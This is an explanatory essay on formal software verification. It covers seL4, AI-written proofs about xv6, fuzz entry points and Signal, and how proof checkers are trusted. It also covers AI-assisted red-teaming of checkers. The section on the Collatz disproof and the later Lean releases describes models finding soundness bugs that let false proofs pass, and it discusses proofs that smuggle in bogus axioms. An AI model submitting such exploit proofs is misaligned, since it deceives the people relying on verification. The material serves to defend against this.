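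Refinement does not preserve every property, and secrecy is an important exception. A kernel could use a secret to decide which of two waiting threads to run. The abstract specification allows either choice, so the refinement proof would still succeed, but another program could infer the secret from the order in which the threads ran. Before proving that seL4 keeps information separate, the team had to remove such choices from the specification.

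Klein, Andronick and colleagues described this and other additions in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014). They proved that a program can change only what its access rights allow, and they verified the fastpath, an optimised route for short messages. They also extended the chain of proof from the C code to the compiled binary. Automated tools translated both into a common language and proved that they behave alike, so users no longer had to assume that the compiler was correct.

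### What the seL4 proof cost, found and assumed

According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the main proof has about 200,000 lines and would fill 3,500 printed pages. It covers 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, so each verified line needed about 27 lines of proof. Design, documentation, coding and verification together took about 25 person-years. Much of this went into new research and tools, and Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, attributes about 11 person-years specifically to seL4's proof. The team expected a similar kernel to take about eight person-years, including programming.

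Proving the first refinement led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes fixed mistakes, such as a missing check on a user's input, and the rest made the proof easier. Testing and early use of the C code had found 16 defects, and the second refinement proof revealed another 144. These were mostly slips, such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification, as the difficult mistakes had already been found during the first proof.

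The team also listed its assumptions. In 2009 these included the correctness of the compiler, the hardware, the 600 lines of assembly code, the 1,200 lines of C that start the machine, and the handling of processor caches. The proof did not cover devices that write to memory without going through the processor. Some of these assumptions, including the one about the compiler, are no longer needed.

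The 2014 proof of information separation does not cover timing channels. Suppose two programs share a cache, the small fast memory next to the processor. If one program uses a lot of it, the other's data gets pushed out and takes longer to fetch. The second program can then learn something about the first by timing its own reads, even though the kernel never let any data pass between them. The mathematical model includes memory and registers but not the time each step takes, so it cannot represent these leaks.

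### AI provers in 2025

For years after 2009, few organisations could afford a project like seL4. AI models began to change this around 2025, though at first mostly with small programs. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked AI models to write a program and a proof for each. They called this "vericoding", in contrast to vibe coding, where people accept AI-written code without such a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass most of the small logical steps to an automatic solver, while Lean users have to supply more of them. The tasks also differed between languages, so this may not fully explain the gap.

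In September of that year, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* encouraged readers to try Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on a problem they knew well. Its author expected that about two hours of work, with a subscription of $20 to $100 a month, would bring some surprising successes and some interesting failures. These results are now a poor guide to what AI can prove, because several groups published AI-written proofs about whole compiled programs in autumn 2026.

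### Turning tests into theorems

Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem carried out the largest of these projects, the one on 123 open-source libraries that Smith described. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the proofs as a defence against AI systems that can find and exploit bugs in ordinary software. The project got its specifications from existing tests.

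The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on enormous numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing a library requires a short test program, or entry point, that passes the input to the library's functions. For a library that reads XML files, the test program might hand the input to the parser and then free the memory. A fuzzer runs this on as many files as time allows. The theorem says that

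> for every input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

The number of such inputs has over 150 million digits. Because the theorem rules out failed assertions, it can be stronger than it first appears. If a test compresses the input, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, the theorem guarantees that they are equal for every input of the permitted size.

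According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved this kind of theorem for 239 entry points in a few weeks. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction.

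Attempting the proofs also uncovered bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. In these cases the theorem applies to the repaired library, so it gives no assurance to anyone still running the old version.

The theorems are about a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, Linux and a fixed amount of memory. Each program runs as a single thread and contains all its library code in one file. The proofs therefore don't cover bugs that appear only when several threads run at once, faults in the real hardware, or programs that load their libraries separately when they start, as most Linux programs do. Most computers and phones use x86 or ARM processors rather than RISC-V, so someone who compiles the same library for a laptop gets a different binary, which the proof doesn't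 cover.

The entry points also limit what the theorem covers. If a test always calls the XML parser with its default settings, the theorem does not cover any other setting, and a function that no test calls could contain any bug. Anthropic and Theorem did not succeed with every target, and they published the specifications of some that Claude could not prove. They also released proofs for the targets whose code needed no changes, and invited others to verify the work.

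In two smaller experiments, Claude proved more than the absence of crashes. It proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matches a formal description of how Python behaves. The description might still have been wrong, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the researchers traced the differences in the remaining programs, about 850, to edge cases they already knew about.

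### An AI-written proof of an operating-system kernel

xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system that MIT has used for teaching since 2006. It makes a good comparison with seL4 because the two kernels are of similar size. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6's 6,657 lines of C and assembly with the help of Claude Code. The proof takes up about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, eight times as many as seL4's, and the whole project took 102 days. If both researchers worked on it throughout, that comes to well under one person-year.

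In some respects, xv6 was a harder target than seL4. The seL4 team designed its kernel to be easy to verify and kept almost all concurrency out of it. xv6 was not designed for verification, runs on several processor cores at once, and can be interrupted in the middle of a kernel operation. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also proved their theorem about the compiled binary, so they did not have to trust the compiler. Their model of RISC-V splits a single instruction into several steps. Their proof includes the start-up and assembly code, which the seL4 team had left out in 2009.

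Eight cores and several devices all change the same memory, so events can happen in an astronomical number of orders. Kaashoek and Zeldovich handled this with concurrent separation logic, in which each piece of code owns part of the machine's state. A function's proof mentions only the state that the function owns, which no other code can change. Shared data belongs to a lock. When a core takes the lock, the proof can assume that the data's invariant holds, but the core must restore the invariant before releasing the lock. An AI agent can therefore work on one function at a time and ignore what the other cores are doing.

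One theorem from this work describes what a user sees on the screen. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system can output only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages, such as the one for running out of memory. This holds for every order of events among the cores and after any number of power cuts. If the user types `echo xx > /sh`, which overwrites the program that reads commands, the theorem allows any output from then on but still guarantees that the kernel stays intact.

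Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that the theorem would also be true of a system that never printed anything, but they say it is easy to run xv6 and see that it responds. They have not proved that every program eventually makes progress, or that one program cannot learn another's secrets. The 2014 work on seL4 covers secrets, apart from leaks through timing.

The effort also revealed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, although many students and teachers had read the code over the years. Another bug was in the official RISC-V model, which is part of the trusted base.

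### Other proofs about compiled programs

In November 2026 Google DeepMind applied a similar approach to the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes a system in which a person guides one AI agent in writing the specification, and other agents then work on the proofs without human guidance. The agents produced roughly 6.5 million lines of Lean about the machine code of Signal's reference library. One of the properties they proved is forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. Another is that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft.

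The security company Zellic has extended this kind of work to x86, the processor family found in most laptops and servers. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports that the company's researchers and AI models produced a proof covering a complete Linux program, including the standard C library. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V, but proving things about the binary works for programs written in any language and doesn't depend on the compiler.

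| Code | What the proof establishes | Lines of proof | Who wrote the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (7,500 lines of C) | The C code does only what the specification allows | 200,000 | People |
| 239 test programs for 123 libraries | No crash on any input under 64 MB | 180 million | Claude |
| xv6 (6,657 lines of C and assembly) | The kernel keeps its invariants, and some commands give only the listed outputs | 1.6 million | Claude Code, following a detailed human plan |
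| Signal's reference library | Several security properties of the protocol | 6.5 million | A team of AI agents |

The line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, because proofs about machine code are longer than proofs about C and there is little reason for an AI to keep a proof short.

### What people learned from writing the proof

The people who proved seL4 correct had to understand it. Whenever a proof step failed, someone had to find out whether the code was wrong, the specification was wrong, or the proof needed another invariant. By the end, team members could explain why a thread list never breaks, and could probably guess which parts of the proof a proposed change would invalidate. But probably none of them could have held all 3,500 pages in mind. They relied on Isabelle to confirm that the parts fitted together, as users of newer proofs rely on Rocq or Lean.

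The xv6 proof was produced without anyone having to understand all of it. The two researchers designed the overall plan and many of the intermediate specifications, and one of them, Kaashoek, is an original author of xv6. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. But they did not inspect the proofs, which they count as a benefit of having Rocq check them. A person who wants to know why some part of xv6 is safe can still look up its specification and invariants in the files, though nobody had to learn them to produce the proof.

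The 123 libraries take this trend further. Other programmers wrote them, and their maintainers may know them well, but Claude did not need that knowledge to write the proofs. Nobody could have read all the proofs in a few weeks. Claude's failed attempts still led to bug fixes, as the failures on seL4 did, so this benefit of verification does not seem to require a human prover. The explanation of why the code is safe is spread through the proofs, in a form that few people would want to read.

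Somebody at the hospital would still have to read the specification and the model of the machine, and these can be long too. The proofs about Signal rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine definitions that people have to trust. Reading them carefully, at one line a minute, would take about 54 eight-hour days.

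## Checking the proof without trusting its author

The supplier of the pump software might report that a proof assistant accepted its proof. The hospital can run the check itself instead of taking the supplier's word for it. But a proof assistant is a large program with bugs of its own, so the hospital also needs some reason to believe the result.

### The de Bruijn criterion

*Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry* (Barendregt, 2007) describes a regress. A complex product needs a proof, a long proof needs a tool to check it, and then somebody has to check the tool. Barendregt argues that the last tool must therefore be simple.

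A proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion, which Barendregt named after the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, if it outputs complete proofs that a small, independent program can check. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, distinguishes two things that people call "the proof": the script that a person or an AI writes, and the proof object, which contains every logical step. The script may contain instructions such as "simplify this" that only one proof assistant can carry out. The small program reads only the proof object, so the check doesn't rely on the software that produced it, which can be complicated, buggy or even malicious.

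Here is a proof object with three lines. F stands for "the flow sensor has failed", S for "the pump stops", and the arrow for "implies".

```
1  F → S    assumption
2  F        assumption
3  S        modus ponens, from lines 1 and 2
```

Modus ponens is the rule that B follows from A → B and A. To check line 3, the program splits line 1 at the arrow, compares the left half with line 2 and the right half with line 3, and finds that both match. If someone swapped F and S in lines 2 and 3, the left half of line 1 would no longer match line 2, and the program would reject the proof. The rejection would be correct, since the pump might also stop because its bag is empty. The program can confirm that S follows from the two assumptions, but it has no information about pumps and cannot check whether line 1 is true of this one.

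Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, because the checker examines only the steps it is given. If a library holds 1,000 statements and a step can try to combine any two of them, each step has a million options, and there are about 10^60 ways to attempt ten steps.

Checking can still be slow if a step involves a calculation. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) gives the example of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that no computer could work out its value at 100. Checking that ack(100) − ack(100) = 0 by calculating both terms would never finish, but the same result follows from a trivial proof that n − n = 0 for every n.

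Pollack suggests that sceptics read the code of a simple checker instead of the proofs. They need to read it only once, but this saves effort only if the checker is shorter than the proofs. Pollack recalls a remark by J Moore, one of the creators of the early prover NQTHM, that for years its code was longer than all the proofs it had checked. During those years, a sceptic would have had less to read by going through the proofs themselves.

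In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof gradually, by discussing and using it, whereas people can only believe a machine-checked proof blindly or not at all. Pollack agreed with their account of mathematicians, but argued that trust in a machine-checked proof can build up in much the same way if many people check it with programs they have each examined.

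### Milner's design, which stores no proof

In 1972, the computer scientist Robin Milner had a proof assistant at Stanford whose proofs kept filling the computer's memory of little more than a megabyte. He designed its successor, Edinburgh LCF, to store theorems but discard the steps used to prove them.

Milner used the programming language to make this safe. LCF has a data type called "theorem", and only the rules of logic can create data of that type. Modus ponens becomes a function that takes two theorems. Given F → S and F, it returns the theorem S, but given F → S and S, it stops with an error. The rest of the system may contain any number of bugs, but the language lets it create theorems only by calling functions like this one. Once S exists, the system doesn't need to store its proof.

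Isabelle, the proof assistant behind the seL4 proofs, has this design. A hospital that received an Isabelle proof would rerun its script and have to trust the part of Isabelle that creates theorems.

The two designs are closer than they look. According to *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, one could say that an LCF system satisfies the de Bruijn criterion, except that each proof exists only for a moment, while the system checks it. Developers can easily modify such a system to write the steps to a file for a separate checker. According to the blog Mathematics and Computation (2016), users of Rocq, which does store proof objects, seldom exchange those objects and instead download and rerun one another's scripts.

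### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, produced with the help of AI. Lean's official proof checker accepted it, and so did a version of Chris Bailey's nanoda, the main independent checker, which is written in Rust. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the argument to a short proof of "False", the statement that can never be true. Every other statement follows from False, so the same trick could have "proved" either that the pump respects its dose limit or that it doesn't.

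In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), traces the failure to two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. (The kernel is the proof checker.) Lean users can define data types that contain other types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The official checker handles such a definition by generating a simpler one. The simpler version omitted any parameter that the data never used, so the checker never inspected that parameter. nanoda did inspect it, but failed to verify a type name in expressions that extract one field from a record. Kumar's proof contained an expression that the official checker skipped and nanoda wrongly accepted.

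Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. nanoda's bug had already been fixed, because Jeremy Chen had found it earlier, but the version that accepted the disproof was a week old. A third checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its treatment of these types was a port of the official code, though written in a different language.

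It is unclear whether the AI knew about both bugs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean and reviewed the fix, suggested that models had become strong enough to find such bugs.

An ordinary Lean file could not have triggered the official checker's bug, because another part of Lean would have rejected the definition first. But Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean processes them, and such a program can pass a definition straight to the checker. Some people proposed restricting these programs, but De Moura called this misguided because a dishonest author could also tamper with the compiled files or the computer's memory. The checker has to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from.

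### Whether stored proofs are worth their cost

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, responded to the Collatz affair within days. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that Milner made proof objects unnecessary half a century ago and that they waste memory. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own checker had accepted. He compared relying on an independent checker to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

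Paulson thinks that storing proof objects has led to soundness bugs, the very errors it is meant to guard against. The systems that store them tend to build a lot into the checker, including Lean's rules for data types and Rocq's rules for recursive functions, and both have led to such bugs. Isabelle and its relatives start from a few axioms and derive data types and recursion from them. The work is tedious, but it happens outside the code that creates theorems, so a mistake there can't produce a false theorem. Paulson does not claim that Isabelle has been free of soundness bugs. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends the smaller systems HOL Light and HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

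De Moura argues for proof objects because they can be checked separately from the programs that produced them. The hospital can check a stored proof in a process that the author's programs never touched. It can also use a checker written by someone else, and de Moura notes that the Collatz proof needed two different bugs to get past two checkers.

Better evidence emerged over the following weeks than either of them had in July. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to attack Lean's checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the notes for the August release, lists five fixes for soundness bugs, including the Collatz one. Two of the five could have let an invalid proof pass even when people followed the recommended procedure for untrusted proofs, unless they also used an independent checker. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026),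 Patrick Hulin had found another of the five in July with GPT-5.6 Sol.

In September, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) described three more ways to prove False, all reported by Selsam. One was a fault in Lean's runtime, so it could not affect checkers built without that runtime. The table shows nanoda's results on the other two.

| Fault in the official checker | What nanoda did |
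|---|---|
| Never inspected an unused parameter (Collatz, July) | A week-old version accepted the false proof |
| Other mistakes that Selsam had found by 1 August | Caught all of them |
| Combined remembered equalities, so its answers depended on the order of the questions | Caught both false proofs that exploited this |
| Assumed that an expression was not a logical statement when it couldn't tell | Accepted the false proof |

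Paulson's remark about independent checkers would be harder to defend now, because nanoda caught false proofs that the official checker had missed. These were deliberate attacks, though, so they are weak evidence of how often the two checkers would give different results on an honest proof. The last row also shows that two checkers with different authors can make the same mistake. But Paulson seems to be right about the size of the checker, since the Collatz bug was in the sort of code that Isabelle keeps outside its core.

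### A checker with a proof of its own

Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, and the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection, now has 36. Each new one makes it less likely that a false proof gets past all of them, but any checker may have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) argues that the real remedy is a verified checker, one proved never to accept a false statement.

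Breitner's first attempt, in July, was more modest. He asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in a small LCF-style system for set theory. This would have shown that the checker was right about each proof it accepted, but not that it was always right. The modified checker worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, but was too slow for practical use.

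The attempt left behind a useful tool, lean-inductive-models, which builds Lean's complicated data types from five basic ones and proves that they satisfy the expected rules. This is close to the tedious work that Paulson recommends. The tool also caught the two false proofs in the third row of the table.

Breitner then supervised Claude while it wrote a new checker, con-leche, and proved it consistent. The proof interprets Lean's logic in set theory, using a method that Carneiro had worked out. Each Lean expression e stands for a set, written [e]. In Lean a statement is a type, and its proofs are the members of that type. The central claim is roughly that

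> if con-leche accepts e as a member of the type t, then [e] is an element of [t].

False has no proofs, so [False] is the empty set. If con-leche accepted some p as a proof of False, then [p] would be an element of the empty set, which is impossible. The argument covers every file that con-leche could accept, including files by authors trying to cheat.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the proof checker con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and needs fewer processor instructions than the official checker. In November, people used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

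The proof about con-leche makes assumptions too, including that the set theory it uses is consistent. Most mathematicians would accept this, and some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so nobody can prove in Lean, without further assumptions, that Lean's logic is consistent.

The official Lean checker also checked the proof about con-leche, although con-leche was written because of doubts about that checker. Pollack foresaw this circularity in 1997. Verifying a checker requires another long formal proof, which people can believe only if they already have a checker they trust. He thought a computer simple enough to understand directly might offer a way out. The circularity is less worrying in practice, because con-leche could be unsound despite its proof only if the proof depended on an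 unnoticed bug in the official checker, and anyone can recheck the proof with nanoda.

Finally, the proof concerns con-leche's source code, but a computer runs a compiled version, and Lean's compiler or runtime could have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, refines con-leche's checking algorithm in much the same sense as seL4's C code refines its specification. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in the Rust compiler, so if such a bug let a false proof past con-leche, con-ron should still reject it. Both checkers still need a working processor. Pollack considered this a real difference from ordinary mathematics, because belief in a machine-checked proof depends partly on physics.

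The verification of lean4lean may soon be complete as well. De Moura expected this within a few months, and Breitner mentions rumours that AI has already finished the theory behind it.

### The procedure for an untrusted proof

Lean's manual distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who may try to mislead the user. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a precaution, since Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. For such proofs the manual recommends a tool called comparator, which the hospital would use like this:

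1. Somebody at the hospital writes the theorem's statement in a separate file, on a computer that the supplier has not touched.
2. Comparator builds the supplier's files in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because a program hidden in them could otherwise delete or alter the hospital's files.
3. Comparator exports the finished proof and, outside the sandbox, checks that it proves the hospital's statement and uses only permitted axioms.
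4. The official checker replays the exported proof, followed by any other checkers the hospital has chosen.

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The three standard axioms are, roughly, that two statements that imply each other count as equal, that one can pick an element from any non-empty collection, and that one can treat related objects as the same. Any other axiom needs an explanation, because a supplier could declare as an axiom that the dose never exceeds the limit and then "prove" the hospital's theorem in one line.

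Unfinished work also appears in the list of axioms. Lean authors can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean then treats the unproved statement as an axiom. The blue check marks in Lean's editor don't rule this out, because a theorem gets them even if it depends on an unfinished earlier result. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows the check marks beside a bogus proof that exploited a fault in Lean's runtime. A fourth entry in the list of axioms exposed the problem.

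Buzzard first asks whether the statement is right. He then asks whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second checker agrees, which are much the same things that comparator checks. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies all four questions to the website's own 26 Lean files. Six checkers accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, eight theorems now listed an axiom that the site had not mentioned, and thirteen descriptions claimed more than the files proved. The eight theorems had not changed, but Lean's library now used the extra axiom to prove a fact they relied on. The hospital should therefore keep a copy of the exact version of Lean it used.

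### What the procedure costs for a very long proof

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was a severe test of this procedure. Dozens of Claude agents generated about six billion tokens (fragments of words) and proved about 30,300 theorems. The final proof uses 29,500 of them. Anthropic reports that Lean accepted the proof, that the proof uses only the three standard axioms, and that comparator matched its statement with the one in Mathlib.

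Buzzard wanted to see this for himself. He tried to compile the 13 million lines in a sandbox on his own machine, but quickly ran out of memory. He recounts on Xena that he told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. The check would have been more independent if he had not borrowed the machine from the proof's author.

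Even so, this was far easier than checking the original, because Buzzard, though he needed a large computer, did not have to follow the argument. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Several mathematicians examined it for two months before a question from one of them exposed a serious gap. Wiles took about a year to repair it, partly with Richard Taylor's help.

Rechecking a proof with several checkers is getting easier for projects of ordinary size. Since October 2026 Lean has come with nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. A single command runs all four, along with the official checker and a variant of it that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. But de Moura warns that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to the largest projects. One repository already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion.

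Speed may not be the main obstacle, since at the rate con-leche checks Mathlib, 13 million lines would take about nine minutes. De Moura wants a more compact format for exported proofs, and checkers that can recheck only what has changed. Until these exist, the very long proofs that AI systems write and nobody reads will be the hardest to recheck independently.

The hospital's proof might be long too, since proofs about compiled programs have reached millions of lines. The hospital's contract could require the supplier to deliver a proof small enough for the hospital, or a laboratory of its choice, to build and recheck on its own machines.

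## Finding what the proof takes for granted

Even if the hospital rechecks the supplier's proof and finds nothing wrong, the theorem is still about a mathematical description of the pump's software and the computer that runs it. It holds for the pump at a patient's bedside only if that description is accurate, which the proof cannot establish.

### The layers below a proof

A proof about a program's source code depends on several layers of the trusted base. For each layer, the table gives a hypothetical fault that could cause the wrong dose even though the proof is valid.

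| Layer | What the proof assumes | A possible fault in the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Programming language | The formal meaning of each statement is the real one | The proof treats integers as unlimited, but on the pump a large total wraps round to a negative number |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code does | The compiler removes a dose check that it wrongly treats as unnecessary |
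| Runtime (support code that every program in the language uses) | It manages memory correctly | It reserves too little space for a log entry, which then overwrites the dose limit |
| Operating system | Reading, writing and waiting work as described | A read returns only part of a message, and "25 ml over 60 minutes" becomes "25 ml over 6" |
| Processor model | The formal description of the processor matches the design | The model omits a delay between two processor cores, so one of them uses an old dose limit |
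| Physical chip | The chip follows its design | A stray particle flips one bit, and 4 ml an hour becomes 68 |
| Users | Staff use the pump as the specification expects | A nurse enters a weight in pounds instead of kilograms, so the dose is 2.2 times too large |

Some proofs rely on fewer of these. The seL4 team, for example, later removed the compiler from its list of assumptions. Three searches for bugs in verified software give some idea of which layers fail in practice.

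### Random programs against C compilers

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. Correct compilers should all produce the same output, so a compiler whose output differed from the majority probably had a bug.

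This works only if each program has a single correct output, which is hard to arrange in C. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer. When a program does one of these things, the compiler may do anything. In one case, this let a compiler remove a security check from Google's Native Client. The standard also lists 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler can choose between several options. Csmith avoids both undefined and unspecified behaviour by analysing each piece of code before adding it to the program, and by putting checks around risky arithmetic.

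Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code. One Linux release came with a version of the GCC compiler that treated 1 as greater than 255 when the two numbers had different types.

One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its translation steps preserve the meaning of the program. Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code, all in its front end, which the proof did not cover. One of them affected the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)`. In C, `1 && x` gives 1 if x is non-zero and 0 otherwise. Both are greater than −1, so the comparison should be true, but the code CompCert generated made it false. CompCert had apparently treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295.

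Another fault was in CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has 16 bits for a memory offset, so the offset must lie between −32,768 and 32,767. The description left out this limit, and CompCert generated an instruction with an offset of −44,432. CompCert's developers had relied on the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject such instructions, and it rejected this one.

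Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified middle section, which optimises the code, after about six years of processor time. They had found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to part of the front end.

The other compilers later caught up on this test. Regehr, a member of the team, ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1. CompCert made no errors, and GCC made only one, in the first million. But GCC's developers had spent years fixing bugs that Csmith found, so the near-tie on Csmith's programs doesn't show that GCC is as reliable as CompCert on other code.

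### Bugs around three verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a search for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers and have proofs that the copies stay consistent. The team read the code and specifications, and checked for bugs already known from unverified systems. They also built a tool that duplicates and reorders network messages, interrupts disk writes and makes the operating system return errors. In more than eight months they found 16 bugs.

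| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A client could hide a second command inside a request |
| Specification | 2 | A server could carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries could lead the tool to accept an incorrect program |

None of the bugs found were in the protocols that keep the copies consistent, although these protocols are notoriously difficult and mature unverified systems have many bugs in theirs. The bugs were in small components, typically a few hundred lines long.

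The hidden-command bug was in Verdi, whose server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands. If a client asked for a key whose name contained a line break followed by another command, the server would carry out both. The server then sent two replies where the client expected one, so the client matched later replies to the wrong requests. In one test, the client asked for one key and received another key's value. A pump that looked up dose limits this way could receive another patient's dose limit.

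Another Verdi bug was in code that Rocq (then called Coq) had generated from verified definitions. A function built a list of the requests that a server had missed, calling itself once for each. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function used up the memory set aside for such calls and crashed. In the proof this memory has no limit, so the theorem was true of the function but not of the running program. Bentley's proof of binary search similarly treated integers as having no maximum size.

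The IronFleet specification did not forbid carrying out a request twice. The program filtered out duplicates, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about this and that the property they had set out to prove does not require filtering duplicates. Whether the omission counts as a bug depends on what users expect. A hospital would expect a pump to carry out "give 5 ml" only once.

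The study covered only three systems and 16 bugs, which is a small sample. The team also focused on the systems' own code and specifications, so the study may understate faults in other layers, such as the operating system. Still, IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three, and the team found no shim-layer bugs in it.

### A compression program that AI wrote and proved

Both of those studies involved proofs that people had written, but ten AI agents wrote the compression program lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean. One of the program's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, who later simplified the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, had Claude attack the program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes the results.

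Gopinathan first removed all the theorems and documentation, because Claude might give up early if it learned that the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against similar software. It found no memory errors in the verified code in 105,823,818 runs, but found two bugs outside that code.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. On a 64-bit computer such sums wrap round at 2^64, so when n is 2^64 − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. The program then reads up to n bytes from a file into that space and overwrites the memory beyond it. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this if its stated data size is 2^64 − 1 bytes. Every version of Lean 4 released until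 then had this bug.

The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. This code uses the size stated in the file without checking it, so a file with a stated size of several exabytes makes the program request more memory than the computer has and crash. The agents had not proved anything about this part.

The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but the proofs may be only part of the reason. Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, and Claude, unaware of the proofs, attributed the result to Lean's type system. The theorem about compressing and decompressing covers only files that lean-zip itself produced, and an attacker would send other files.

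### Why a clean test says less about an attack

If a program passes n random tests without a failure, a standard rule of thumb is that its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For lean-zip's verified code, this gives less than one memory error in 35 million runs. That estimate is optimistic because a fuzzer's runs are not independent. It also applies only to inputs like the ones the fuzzers generated, whereas an attacker who knows of one bad input can send it every time.

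Only about two dozen of the 2^64 possible sizes trigger the overflow in Lean's runtime, so someone choosing sizes at random would almost certainly never find one. Fuzzers can find them because they try extreme values, as attackers do. But a backdoor could open for a single arbitrary 64-bit number, and 105 million random guesses would have about a one in 170 billion chance of hitting it. A proof that the program never reveals its data would rule out the backdoor, however rare the input.

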